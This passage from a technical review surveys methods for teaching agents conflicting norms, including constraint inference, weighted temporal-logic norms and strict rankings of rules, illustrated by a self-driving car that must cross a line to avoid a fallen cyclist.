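This model can favour compromises that a weighted average cannot. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule-following policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average gives the middle action 1/3 and the other two a total of 2/3, so the middle action can never be more likely than both of the others. People often prefer the middle option in such choices, and the attention model can reproduce this. But compromise can be unsafe in driving, where half a swerve can cross the line and still hit the cyclist.

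The researchers compared the methods in 100 random grids. At every setting of the weights, the attention model reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average. It also broke fewer rules. Part of this advantage may come from how each method handles randomness. When all the weight is on one policy, the attention model always takes that policy's best action, while the weighted average still picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities.

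A program that computed the best policy produced the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that the trade-offs were human-like. Both methods matched the demonstrations best when the rules had most of the weight. This makes sense because the policy trained with penalties already accounts for the task, so mixing in the task policy counts it twice. Glazier and colleagues planned to run experiments with people.

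Glazier and colleagues also describe a system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for the game Pac-Man in 2019. It has an ethical policy, based on a reward learned by IRL, and a policy that plays the game as well as possible. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which option works best, predicts which policy to follow. Glazier and colleagues object that nobody can extract the individual rules from this system or transfer them to another game. If two norms conflicted, choosing the ethical policy would not be enough to resolve the conflict, because that policy includes both norms. Its learned reward would still have to determine which one gives way.

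### Unfamiliar actions and competing constraints

More recent work studies how cautious a learner should be about actions it has never seen, and what to do when one constraint makes another harder to satisfy. Both problems also arise in norm conflicts.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy without inferring the rules. Their method, SCOPIL, maximizes the task reward while keeping the policy's action probabilities close to the expert's choices in the recorded states. They tested it on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without entering forbidden areas. In the simplest version, SCOPIL broke 0.09 rules per game, compared with 1.54 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. The experts went around a forbidden circle on either side, and Anwar and colleagues' method tended to steer between the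 two routes, through the circle. Demonstrations from drivers who resolve a norm conflict in different ways could cause the same kind of error.

A harder version had seven circles and two lines, and avoiding one could make it harder to avoid another. SCOPIL broke an average of 1.71 rules per game, with no other method for comparison. Although these constraints compete, they are not a norm conflict, because a player could satisfy them all together, as the human players did except at a couple of starting positions.

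Papadopoulos and Vouros examine caution more directly in a later paper, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026). They point out that the earlier classifier method judges a whole trajectory by multiplying each step's ζ value. One unfamiliar step can therefore make the entire trajectory look forbidden, which leaves the agent no reason to return to safety afterwards. Yet an agent may also accept a step of doubtful safety if the reward is high enough.

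Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, SafeQIL, evaluates each state separately. The agent receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in states that don't. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar recorded state. They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. In the table, VICRL is an ICRL method that estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints, and "no constraints" is a standard reinforcement learner that maximizes the task reward.

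| Task | Human: reward, violation cost | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past hazards | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 |
| Press the right button | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 |

SafeQIL always had a lower violation cost than the unconstrained learner, but its reward was negative in the last two tasks. People did all four tasks without any violations. The results therefore show how far these methods fall short of people at keeping rules, but not what the methods do when a rule has to be broken.

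SafeQIL's penalty depends only on how unfamiliar a state is. It encourages a car that has crossed the line to return to its own side, which is one of the driver's duties after a swerve. But the road looks familiar again once the cyclist is behind the car, so staying in lane could end the penalty sooner than swerving would.

Some methods deliberately favor strict constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as seeking constraints that are, with high probability, at least as strict as the real ones. This is a sensible precaution for a single rule, but in the cyclist case, an overly strict rule against crossing makes the car more likely to hit someone.

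Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer rules from behaviour close to the expert's. Their learner uses the demonstrations to model how actions change the state. It then generates slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have chosen it. In simulated robot tasks, the learner recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it needed no recordings of unsafe behaviour.

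The method assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraints, but it could still learn something useful from a driver who swerves out of lane to avoid a fallen cyclist. If the reward counts only travel time, staying in lane would have earned more, so the learner would infer that staying in lane was forbidden there. It would also have to treat the swerve as fully permitted. The car might then act correctly the next time a cyclist fell, but it would not have learned that the driver broke one norm to keep another.

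## Norms written in temporal logic, with weights learned from behaviour

To learn that a driver broke one norm to keep another, a machine must represent each norm separately and measure how badly the driver broke it. Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a logical formula that defines what counts as breaking it, and attach a weight for how much breaking it matters.

### Writing the norms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Its formulas start from propositions, which are true or false in each state, such as "the car is over the line". Ordinary logic connects them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". LTL adds four operators for time:

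- X p: p is true at the next time step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true.

With ¬ for "not", the car's two norms are

G ¬over_line

G ¬hits_person

Operators can also be nested. The formula G (over_line → F ¬over_line) requires a car that has crossed the line to return eventually. The formula G (consents → (gives_care U withdraws)) is roughly the consent norm that IRL failed to learn in the caregiving experiment.

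### Recording history with an automaton

What the patient signaled earlier determines whether the robot should be giving care now. Existing software can convert any LTL formula into an automaton. Like a reward machine, the automaton tracks this history by moving between nodes as propositions become true or false. The automaton for G ¬over_line has two nodes, "kept" and "broken". It starts at "kept", moves to "broken" the first time the car is over the line, and stays there.

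Formulas can also concern the indefinite future, as in "the room is clean again and again, forever". Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use Rabin automata. These specify which nodes a run may visit only finitely often and which it must keep returning to.

The planner then combines the automata with the MDP to form a product MDP. Each product state consists of an ordinary MDP state and the current node of every automaton. For the car, one state might be "in lane, cyclist ahead, line norm kept, person norm kept". Each product state contains all the history needed to evaluate the norms, so the agent can choose its action based on the current product state alone.

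With a single norm, a planner can look for regions of the product MDP where the agent can stay forever without breaking the norm, and then maximise the chance of reaching one. If several norms conflict, no region satisfies them all, so that chance is zero for every policy.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz handle this by letting the agent suspend a norm for one time step. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays at its current node, as if that step had not happened. For each suspended step, the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted for later steps.

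The violation cost of a trajectory τ for a norm N is the cheapest set of steps whose removal would leave a trajectory that satisfies the norm:

Viol_N(τ) = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the removed steps t

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected total

w₁Viol₁(τ) + w₂Viol₂(τ) + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car reaches the fallen cyclist at step 2. If it swerves, it is over the line at steps 2, 3 and 4. The penalty for removing those steps is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 2.20, times the weight on crossing. If it stays in lane, it hits the cyclist at step 2, and the penalty is 0.81 times the weight on hitting a person. If the weight is 1 on crossing and 10 on hitting a person, the penalty is 2.2 for swerving and 8.1 for staying, so the car swerves. It swerves whenever the weight on hitting a person is more than 2.71 times the weight on crossing.

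Each extra step over the line adds to the penalty, so the car can keep the penalty lower by returning promptly to its own side. The planner can also use a task reward, but only to choose among actions that satisfy the norms equally well. A car behind a tractor therefore stays there however late its passenger is, because staying there breaks no norm.

### The vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated robot that cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them. They gave the robot four norms with hand-chosen weights: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and don't let anyone get injured (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

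With only the cleaning norm to follow, the robot could not fully comply, because the person kept making messes and the battery kept running down. It cleaned for as long as it could, then let the rooms get dirty while it recharged. In the other three scenarios, the robot had to choose between norms.

| Scenario | What the robot did | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but soon dries | Waited | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
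| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | Vacuumed it | 200 | Ignore it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone in the other room | Interrupted with a warning and left the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 times the 12.5% chance that the person walks in. In the last scenario, the interruption adds about 4, because there is an 80% chance that the person is still talking when the robot arrives. The other 100 is the penalty for leaving the room dirty forever.

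All of these choices seem sensible, but the last one depends on the discount factor. A weight of 1 counted at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.995, the sum would be 200, the total for the warning would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They use discounting to keep the total finite. Minimising the average weight of violations per step would also do that, but temporary violations would then not matter at all.

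### Measuring badness by duration

The violation cost is based on the assumption that how bad a violation is depends mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this the critical assumption and say it is probably false of real moral norms. Crossing a line for three seconds may be worse than crossing it for one, but hitting a cyclist is serious even though the impact is brief.

A large weight can compensate for a short duration, but how large it must be depends on details of the model, so the same weights can lead to opposite actions in the same emergency. The car in the example swerves if hitting a person has more than 2.71 times the weight of crossing the line. If the engineer halves the time step and adjusts the discounting to match, the crossing lasts six steps while the impact still lasts one, and the threshold rises to 5.28. If the proposition is instead "a person is injured",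 which stays true after the impact, the threshold falls to 0.27.

Suspension can't resolve every conflict. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two patients, and its norms are F treated_A and F treated_B. It can't satisfy both, and ignoring some time steps won't get the second patient treated. The planner gives the same maximum cost to every state from which the norms can't all be satisfied, even with suspension. Every action therefore ties again, even if one patient's norm has a far larger weight. Writing the norms as G treated_A and G treated_B avoids this, because each step that a patient goes untreated then adds to the cost. The cleaning norm in the vacuum experiment has that form.

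### Finding the weights from behaviour

In the vacuum experiment, people chose the weights. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* instead starts with the norms and some recorded behaviour, and finds the weights that best explain that behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz do this in four steps.

First, they convert the recordings into an observed policy. They work out which product states the demonstrator passed through and list the actions taken in each. They assume the demonstrator acted optimally, so they treat every listed action as permissible and give each the same probability, regardless of how often the demonstrator took it. If 999 drivers stay in lane and one drifts over the line in the same state, the observed policy gives each action 50%.

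Next, they need a prediction of what an agent with given weights would do. They use a Boltzmann policy, which makes costly actions exponentially less likely:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(−β · Viol(s, a))

Viol(s, a) is the expected weighted violation cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β controls how strongly the policy favors the action with the lowest violation cost. The optimal policy would be less convenient because it changes abruptly as the weights change and gives most actions zero probability.

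They then compare the two policies using relative entropy, also called KL divergence. In each state, it is

D = sum over actions of π_observed(a|s) · log(π_observed(a|s) / π(a|s))

D is zero when the policies agree and grows as they diverge. The objective is the discounted total of D along the paths the observed policy would follow. States the demonstrator never visited count as zero.

Finally, they adjust the weights to reduce the objective. For each norm, the slope is β times

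(violation cost of the observed actions) − (violation cost the Boltzmann policy expects)

and each weight moves in the opposite direction to its slope. If the demonstrator breaks a norm more than the model predicts, that norm loses weight, much as in maximum-entropy IRL. The slope is approximate, because it ignores the fact that new weights would also change what the agent does later. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change the behaviour, so Kasenberg and Scheutz require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. After each step, they project the weights back onto the nearest set that meets these conditions.

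For example, a recording might show one driver swerving around the cyclist, with the weight on each norm starting at 0.5. Counting from the moment of the swerve, swerving violates the line norm by 2.71, and staying in lane violates the person norm by 1. If β is 5, the model gives the swerve a probability of only 1.4%. The observed violation of the line norm is 2.71 and the expected violation is 0.04, so the weight on that norm falls. For the person norm, the observed violation is 0 and the expected violation is 0.99, so its weight rises. Swerving becomes the better action once the weight on the person norm passes 0.73.

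Writing the norms in logic does not help if the recordings contain no conflicts. On an empty road, nothing the driver does can break the person norm, while more weight on the line norm brings the model's predictions closer to the behaviour of drivers who stay in lane. Since the weights must sum to one, the best fit gives the line norm a weight of 1 and the person norm a weight of 0. With these weights, the car hits the cyclist even though it has a formula that forbids hitting people.

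### The experiment on a 3×3 grid

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell and should spend as much time as possible in the "good" cell at the top left, while avoiding the "bad" cell between the two. In LTL, the norms are G good_cell and G ¬bad_cell. The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise, so even passing next to the bad cell is risky.

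The best behaviour depends on the ratio of the weight on avoiding the bad cell to the weight on being in the good one:

- Below about 1.82, the agent walks straight through the bad cell.
- Between 1.82 and 9.5, it goes around through the center cell.
- Between 9.5 and 14, it takes the longer way along the right-hand side.
- Above 14, it gives up on the good cell, which is next to the bad one, and just stays away.

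The researchers chose one set of weights from each range and used their own planner to produce ten demonstrations of ten steps for each set. They then gave the learner the two true norms and two opposite "distraction" norms, G ¬good_cell and G bad_cell, to which the demonstrator gave no weight. The recovered weights below are in the order good cell, avoid bad cell, avoid good cell, bad cell.

| Demonstrator's route | True weights | Recovered weights | True ratio | Recovered ratio |
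|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Through the center | 0.25, 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92, 0, 0 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Stays away | 0.06, 0.94, 0, 0 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 | 15.7 | no finite ratio |

In the first three cases, the recovered ratio is in the correct range and the learned policy matches the demonstrator's in all nine cells. In the first case, this includes the bottom-right cell, which the demonstrator never visited.

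The learned weights are incorrect, and the recordings could not have determined the correct ones. Every ratio between 1.82 and 9.5 produces the same best action in every cell, so a demonstrator with a ratio of 3 behaves just like one with a ratio of 2.1 or 9. But in a new grid where the threshold for avoiding the bad cell was 2.5, the demonstrator would go around it and the learner would walk through it. Similarly, a single swerve shows that the weight on hitting a person is more than 2.71 times the weight on crossing the line, but it gives no upper limit. To find one, the learner would need to see a driver keep to the line norm when breaking it for longer would avoid a smaller harm. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that more varied demonstrations would determine the weights more accurately.

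In the fourth case, the learner gave no weight to the good cell and a weight of 0.066 to avoiding it. The learned policy differs from the demonstrator's in four cells. In two of them, the difference has no effect because both policies push against a wall. But the demonstrator leaves the bad cell by moving up into the good one, whereas the learner moves right into the center. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their value of β was too low, and they report that higher values generally give better results but take longer to converge. The demonstrations may also have been ambiguous, because someone who has given up on a place and someone who is avoiding it both stay away.

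### Learning the formulas

Inverse norm conflict resolution needs a list of candidate norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already tried to learn a formula from behaviour. They score a formula by the violation cost of the observed behaviour minus the violation cost of acting at random, because a formula such as G true fits any behaviour. A good formula has a very negative score, which means the demonstrator satisfied it much better than chance. They also prefer formulas with fewer symbols.

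The researchers had too many possible formulas to check one by one, so they used a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II. It starts with 100 formulas, swaps parts between them, changes symbols at random, and keeps the ones that do best on fit and simplicity. After 50 rounds, it returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both. The researchers ran this search 20 times for each test and considered only formulas that begin with G.

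In the first test, an agent could "try" or "not try" to reach a good state, and trying worked 1% of the time. The demonstrator, whose norm was G good, always tried and succeeded once in 30 steps. When the researchers scored formulas by the states the agent reached, the search found the right norm in only 2 of the 20 runs. In the others, it returned G false, which no behaviour can satisfy and which had the same score. When they scored formulas by the actions the agent chose, the search found the right norm in all 20 runs. Similarly, a driver who swerves on ice and hits the cyclist anyway broke the norm against hitting people if judged by the outcome, but was trying to keep it.

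The second test was another vacuum robot, whose norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned that formula among its best, but always returned G clean and G F clean, which are shorter and fit the behaviour about as well or better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say G clean is arguably a better description, since it leads to identical behaviour. The behaviour is identical in this room, but the two norms could differ in a conflict. If the robot had to stop for an hour and someone else could clean the room during that time, G clean would stop adding to the violation cost once the room was clean, however little vacuuming the robot had done.

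This method tolerates violations better than hard constraint inference. If one driver among a thousand swerves around a cyclist, G ¬over_line has a few steps of violation cost but still fits the data far better than chance. Scobee and Sastry's method would reject that rule. However, both methods have the same difficulty with recordings from an empty road. Random driving there never hits anyone either, so G ¬hits_person scores exactly zero and the search has no basis for returning it.

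The method also searches for a single formula that explains all of the demonstrator's behaviour. Kasenberg (2018) points out in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* that this behaviour may be a compromise between inconsistent principles, and leaves learning several norms together with their weights to future work.

### Running time and the choice of demonstrator

The product MDP grows exponentially with the number of norms. Ten norms with two-node automata multiply the number of states by up to 1,024 and give the agent 1,024 combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step. With 20 norms, both figures exceed a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz say this makes their algorithm impractical on real systems. They suggest considering only the norms likely to be relevant at the time, which seems promising because nearly all the norms in Malle and colleagues' survey applied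 to only one scene. But a planner that left out a norm because it rarely mattered could miss a conflict it was meant to resolve.

Learning formulas is slow even with one norm. The second vacuum test, with 77 states, took about nine hours. In a later review of this work, Scheutz and Little say that the methods "were only feasible in small domains". IRL can be slow too. In their supermarket, a maximum-entropy learner took about 50 hours to recover the reward for fetching a basket. But Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that IRL could easily have recovered suitable rewards in both of their formula-learning tests, probably faster than their own method.

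People must also supply the propositions, as they supply the features for IRL, and the method assumes the learner knows every transition probability.

The choice of demonstrator is the biggest limitation of the evidence. In the grid experiment, the planner that produced the demonstrations minimised the same violation cost that the learner assumed, so the experiment shows that the learner can roughly invert its own planner. It doesn't test whether people trade off norms by duration, or whether the method can handle people's mistakes. The method probably handles them badly, since it counts a single slip as a permissible action.

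### Counting violations differently

In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020) replaced duration with a yes-or-no penalty that depends on whether the agent satisfies a norm over the whole trajectory. They also limited the formulas to ones that a finite sequence of events can settle, which allows simpler automata. The robot with one dose can now choose between its patients, because treating one of them satisfies one norm and the weights determine which. But a car that has crossed the line has already incurred the full penalty, so it has no reason to return unless a separate norm requires it to.

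The paper's main purpose was to let the agent explain its actions. Suppose someone asks a shopping robot why it didn't leave with everything in the shop. The program makes a new plan that gives top priority to leaving with everything, then checks which norms that plan would break. It answers that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking more important norms. A car could explain a swerve in the same way, which would be hard to do with a single learned reward. The explanations only work when each action has one possible outcome, and the running time is still exponential in the number of norms.

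Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, count individual violations and train the agent by trial and error. Their system also handles duties that follow a violation. For example, a merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but one who enters and gets attacked should hand over the goods. They point out that an LTL formula can't state an obligation. G ¬over_line describes a car that is never over the line, which isn't the same as saying it ought not to be. They therefore write formulas that describe when an agent has broken a norm.

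A designer ranks the norms, and the program calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, so the weights are not learned from behaviour. In one test, a merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, followed by avoiding dangerous areas, and the only route to the market went through a dangerous area. The merchant took that route but avoided a second dangerous area, even though going there would have brought in more goods. The program took about two and a half hours to calculate the two penalties, which were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty because a penalty only has to be large enough to produce the right choice, given the task reward and how often the agent would break each norm. For the same reason, the weights that a learner infers from behaviour do not directly measure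 how much people care about each norm.

### Learning weights from people's comparisons

Other researchers have learned weights from people's stated preferences. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) expresses traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as distance and speed. In a pilot study, people compared simulated drives past a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The method predicted their preferences about as well as existing methods and did better on safety.

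Signal temporal logic measures how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. If the rule is to stay at least a meter from pedestrians, a car that passes at three meters scores +2 and one that passes at half a meter scores −0.5. The score for several rules together is the lowest of their weighted scores:

score = min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂, …)

The weights are always positive, so they can't turn a negative score into a positive one. A drive that breaks a rule therefore never scores higher than one that follows every rule, whatever preferences people express. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) showed how to find the best weights exactly. Earlier methods used random sampling or gradient descent, which can produce worse weights. Their method also accepts rankings and demonstrations, and they applied it to robot navigation and to data from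 real Formula 1 races.

The safety guarantee doesn't help in a norm conflict, because every option breaks a rule and so has a negative score. The weights then determine which option scores highest. If swerving takes the car a meter over the line and staying in lane takes it a meter too close to the cyclist, swerving scores higher when the person rule has the larger weight. Unlike in the suspension method, the score depends on the worst moment of a violation, not its length. Because only the lowest score counts, a car that is already breaking a serious rule can break lesser ones without lowering its overall score.

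### Faster searches for formulas

Programs for finding LTL formulas have improved a great deal since the genetic search of 2017. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of the field, describes methods that use constraint solvers or enumerate formulas. It describes one method, which runs on graphics processors, as perhaps the most scalable. The standard problem, as *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) defines it, is to separate good examples from bad ones. Recordings of careful drivers contain hardly any bad examples, so many of these programs would need another source of them.

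Recordings also contain errors. A camera may miss the moment when a wheel touches the line, which changes whether the driver appears to have broken the norm. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider slightly altered versions of each recording and require the formula to fit at least one of them. With uncertain data, they recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. However, a method that can treat a violation as a sensor error might also treat a real swerve as one.

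Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, come closest to learning the norms and their priorities together. Their learner starts with a list of possible events but no list of goals. A person compares pairs of event sequences and may call one better, both equally good, or the two incomparable. The learner uses these answers to build an automaton that sorts sequences into groups and ranks the groups. In their example, a robot pollinates flowers, and its owner most prefers that it pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind.

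If the comparisons are informative enough, the method provably recovers the smallest automaton that represents the person's preferences. For arbitrary comparisons, deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits them is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The automaton also ranks whole outcomes without stating separate norms. It could record that a person prefers swerving to hitting the cyclist, but an engineer would still have to work out which norms explain that preference.

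## Ranking norms in a strict order

A designer who cannot find good weights can rank the norms in a strict order instead. The agent compares two courses of action on the most important norm and looks at the next norm only if they tie, so no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. A strict order is also called lexicographic, because dictionaries sort words the same way.

Suppose crossing the line carries a penalty of 1, and swerving lowers the chance of hitting someone by 0.001. A car that weights its norms swerves only if the penalty for hitting someone is more than 1,000. If the car instead ranks the norm against hitting people first, it swerves for any reduction in that chance, even one in a billion.

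A pure strict order is impractical on a real road because almost every movement of the steering wheel changes the risk slightly. Two options hardly ever tie, so the lower norms almost never affect the choice. Errors in the estimates make this worse. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) points out that two learned values such as 0.999 and 0.998 may differ only because training has not fully converged, yet a strict order would discard the lower one.

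### Ignoring small differences

The usual fix is to treat a difference on the higher norm as a tie when it falls below a threshold. The table compares three cars. One weights hitting a person 1,000 times as heavily as a crossing, one uses a pure strict order, and one uses a strict order that ignores risk differences below 0.001.

| Reduction in risk | Amount of crossing | Weights | Strict order | Strict order with threshold |
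|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1 | Stays | Swerves | Stays |
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | Swerves | Swerves | Stays |
| 0.002 | 1 | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| 0.002 | 10 | Stays | Swerves | Swerves |

With the threshold, the car no longer swerves for trivial reductions, but it also won't clip the line briefly to remove a small risk.

Thresholds can also make choices circular, as Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*. Here is a version of their example for the car:

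| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0012 | 0 |
| B | 0.0006 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

A and B differ in risk by less than 0.001, so the car ranks A, which crosses less, above B. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But A and C differ in risk by more than 0.001, so it ranks C, which is less risky, above A.

Alcaraz avoids the circle by comparing every option with the best one available. The car keeps the options within 0.001 of the lowest risk, which are B and C, and picks B. But removing an option the car would not have chosen can still change its choice. If a parked van blocks C, the lowest available risk rises to 0.0006, A comes within the margin, and the car switches from B to A. A fixed limit, such as accepting any risk below 0.001, doesn't have this problem. If no option meets the limit, the car takes the one with the lowest risk.

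The losses a margin allows can also add up. A car that gives up as much as 0.001 of safety at each decision could give up 0.1 over a hundred decisions.

### Imitation under constraints that cannot all hold

In constrained imitation learning, an engineer trains a policy to copy a demonstrator while obeying written rules. The rules are there because demonstrators sometimes speed or drift out of lane. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, consider what happens when no policy can obey all the rules.

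Their example is a car with a limit on its total acceleration, including braking, and a rule that it must brake hard enough to stop before a pedestrian. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, so a car traveling at 6 m/s with 6 meters to spare has to brake at 3 m/s². If the limit is 2.5 m/s², the car must break either the limit or the stopping rule. One such moment in the recordings makes the whole training problem unsolvable, because the rules apply at every recorded state. Andrews and colleagues advise against deleting these recordings, since the recordings show what an expert does in an emergency.

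The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way of training under constraints, gives each rule a penalty strength γ and a Lagrange multiplier. Each round of training adjusts the policy to reduce the imitation error plus the penalties, then raises each multiplier by γ times the remaining violation of its rule. When the rules are incompatible, the multipliers keep growing, but in convex problems the policy still settles on a compromise that loosens the rules by the smallest total amount.

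For the car that needs to brake at 3 with a limit of 2.5, the compromise is the deceleration a that minimises

γ_limit(a − 2.5)² + γ_pedestrian(3 − a)²

With equal strengths, a is 2.75, so the car exceeds the acceleration limit by 0.25 and still breaks the pedestrian rule by 0.25. Andrews and colleagues instead keep the strength of the pedestrian rule at 15 and lower the strength of the acceleration limit each round, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.67 and so on. The value of a then rises from 2.875 in the first round to 2.989 in the fifteenth, and approaches 3. At 3, the car obeys the pedestrian rule and exceeds the acceleration limit by no more than it has to.

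They prove that the policy converges to one that keeps the important rule exactly, breaks the lesser rule as little as possible and, subject to that, copies the demonstrator as well as possible. If both rules can hold together, it keeps both. The proof requires that:

- the lesser rule's penalty strength shrinks to zero relative to the important rule's, while the strengths for each rule still add up to infinity over the rounds;
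- some policy satisfies the important rule;
- the problem is convex, so that blending two policies gives another allowed policy whose breaches are no worse than the blend of theirs;
- there is no "recession direction", a technical condition that stops the policies from drifting off to infinity;
- the error left over from each round of training shrinks fast enough.

Neural networks generally do not meet the convexity condition, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment, though the results followed the same pattern.

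The experiment used 1,000 simulated recordings of a toy car on an oval track, where a pedestrian sometimes appeared on a crossing at short range. When one did, the simulated expert braked at a constant rate chosen at random between 2 and 3. The acceleration limit was 2.5. Each learned policy drove 2,000 test runs.

| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Hierarchical method | 0% |
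| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both rules, equal penalties | 14% |

The policy trained with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert because it could not brake hard enough. The hierarchical policy hit fewer than the expert because the pedestrian rule specifies how hard to brake, and the expert often braked less than that. Andrews and colleagues did not test a policy with only the pedestrian rule, so the collision rates do not show whether ranking the two rules prevents more collisions than dropping the acceleration limit.

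The designer chooses which rule is more important, and the method handles only two levels of importance. It would suit the fallen cyclist case, with the person norm ranked above the line norm. But the training enforces rules only at recorded states, so the recordings would still need to include a cyclist in the road.

### Turning a ranking into penalties

Reinforcement learners can also use a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) presents norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which the designer ranks compliance with the norms above the agent's task. A theorem prover checks each action against the norms, and the agent receives a penalty for each forbidden action. The agent learns two values for each action, its expected task reward and its expected penalty. It keeps the actions with the smallest expected penalty, then picks the one with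 the highest expected reward.

Alcaraz, who builds on this method, gives the example of a self-driving taxi with a customer waiting nearby. Stopping in the road is worth 100 but breaks a parking rule. Driving to a parking spot is worth 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, but 70 km/h is over the speed limit. The taxi discards the two unlawful actions and drives at 50 km/h. If a single reward covered both the task and the norms, the penalty for stopping in the road would have to be more than 40 to get the same result. Alcaraz objects to such penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty.

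In the strict version, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every action and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

Neufeld tested the method on a small Pac-Man game in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, although eating one earns 200 points. An ordinary learner ate 0.85 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of games. Neufeld's strict learner ate 0.14 ghosts per game and won 82%. A learner that used a weighted sum learned exactly the same policy. When a supervisor program also blocked forbidden moves during play, these two learners ate almost no ghosts and won 86.3% of games. The supervisor alone stopped the ordinary learner from eating ghosts, but that learner won only 46.6% of games because it had never learned to plan around the prohibition.

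A single reward function cannot represent a strict order in general, but weights can match one in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, because it has finitely many policies that take one definite action in each state. Suppose any two of these policies that differ in expected violations differ by at least 0.001, and their task rewards never differ by more than 500. Any weight above 500,000 then selects the same policy as the strict order. The same weight may be too small in another environment, where policies differ by less in expected violations.

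Neufeld and colleagues calculate such weights in their work on ordered normative restraining bolts, the system behind the merchant who has to cross a dangerous area to reach the market. The name comes from the devices that control droids in Star Wars. Once a designer has ranked the norms, the program works in three steps:

1. It finds every policy that would be best under some set of penalties, with the weight on the task fixed at 1.
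2. From these, it picks the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, using the next norm to break ties, and so on down to the task.
3. It finds the penalties with the smallest sum that make this policy score higher than all the others.

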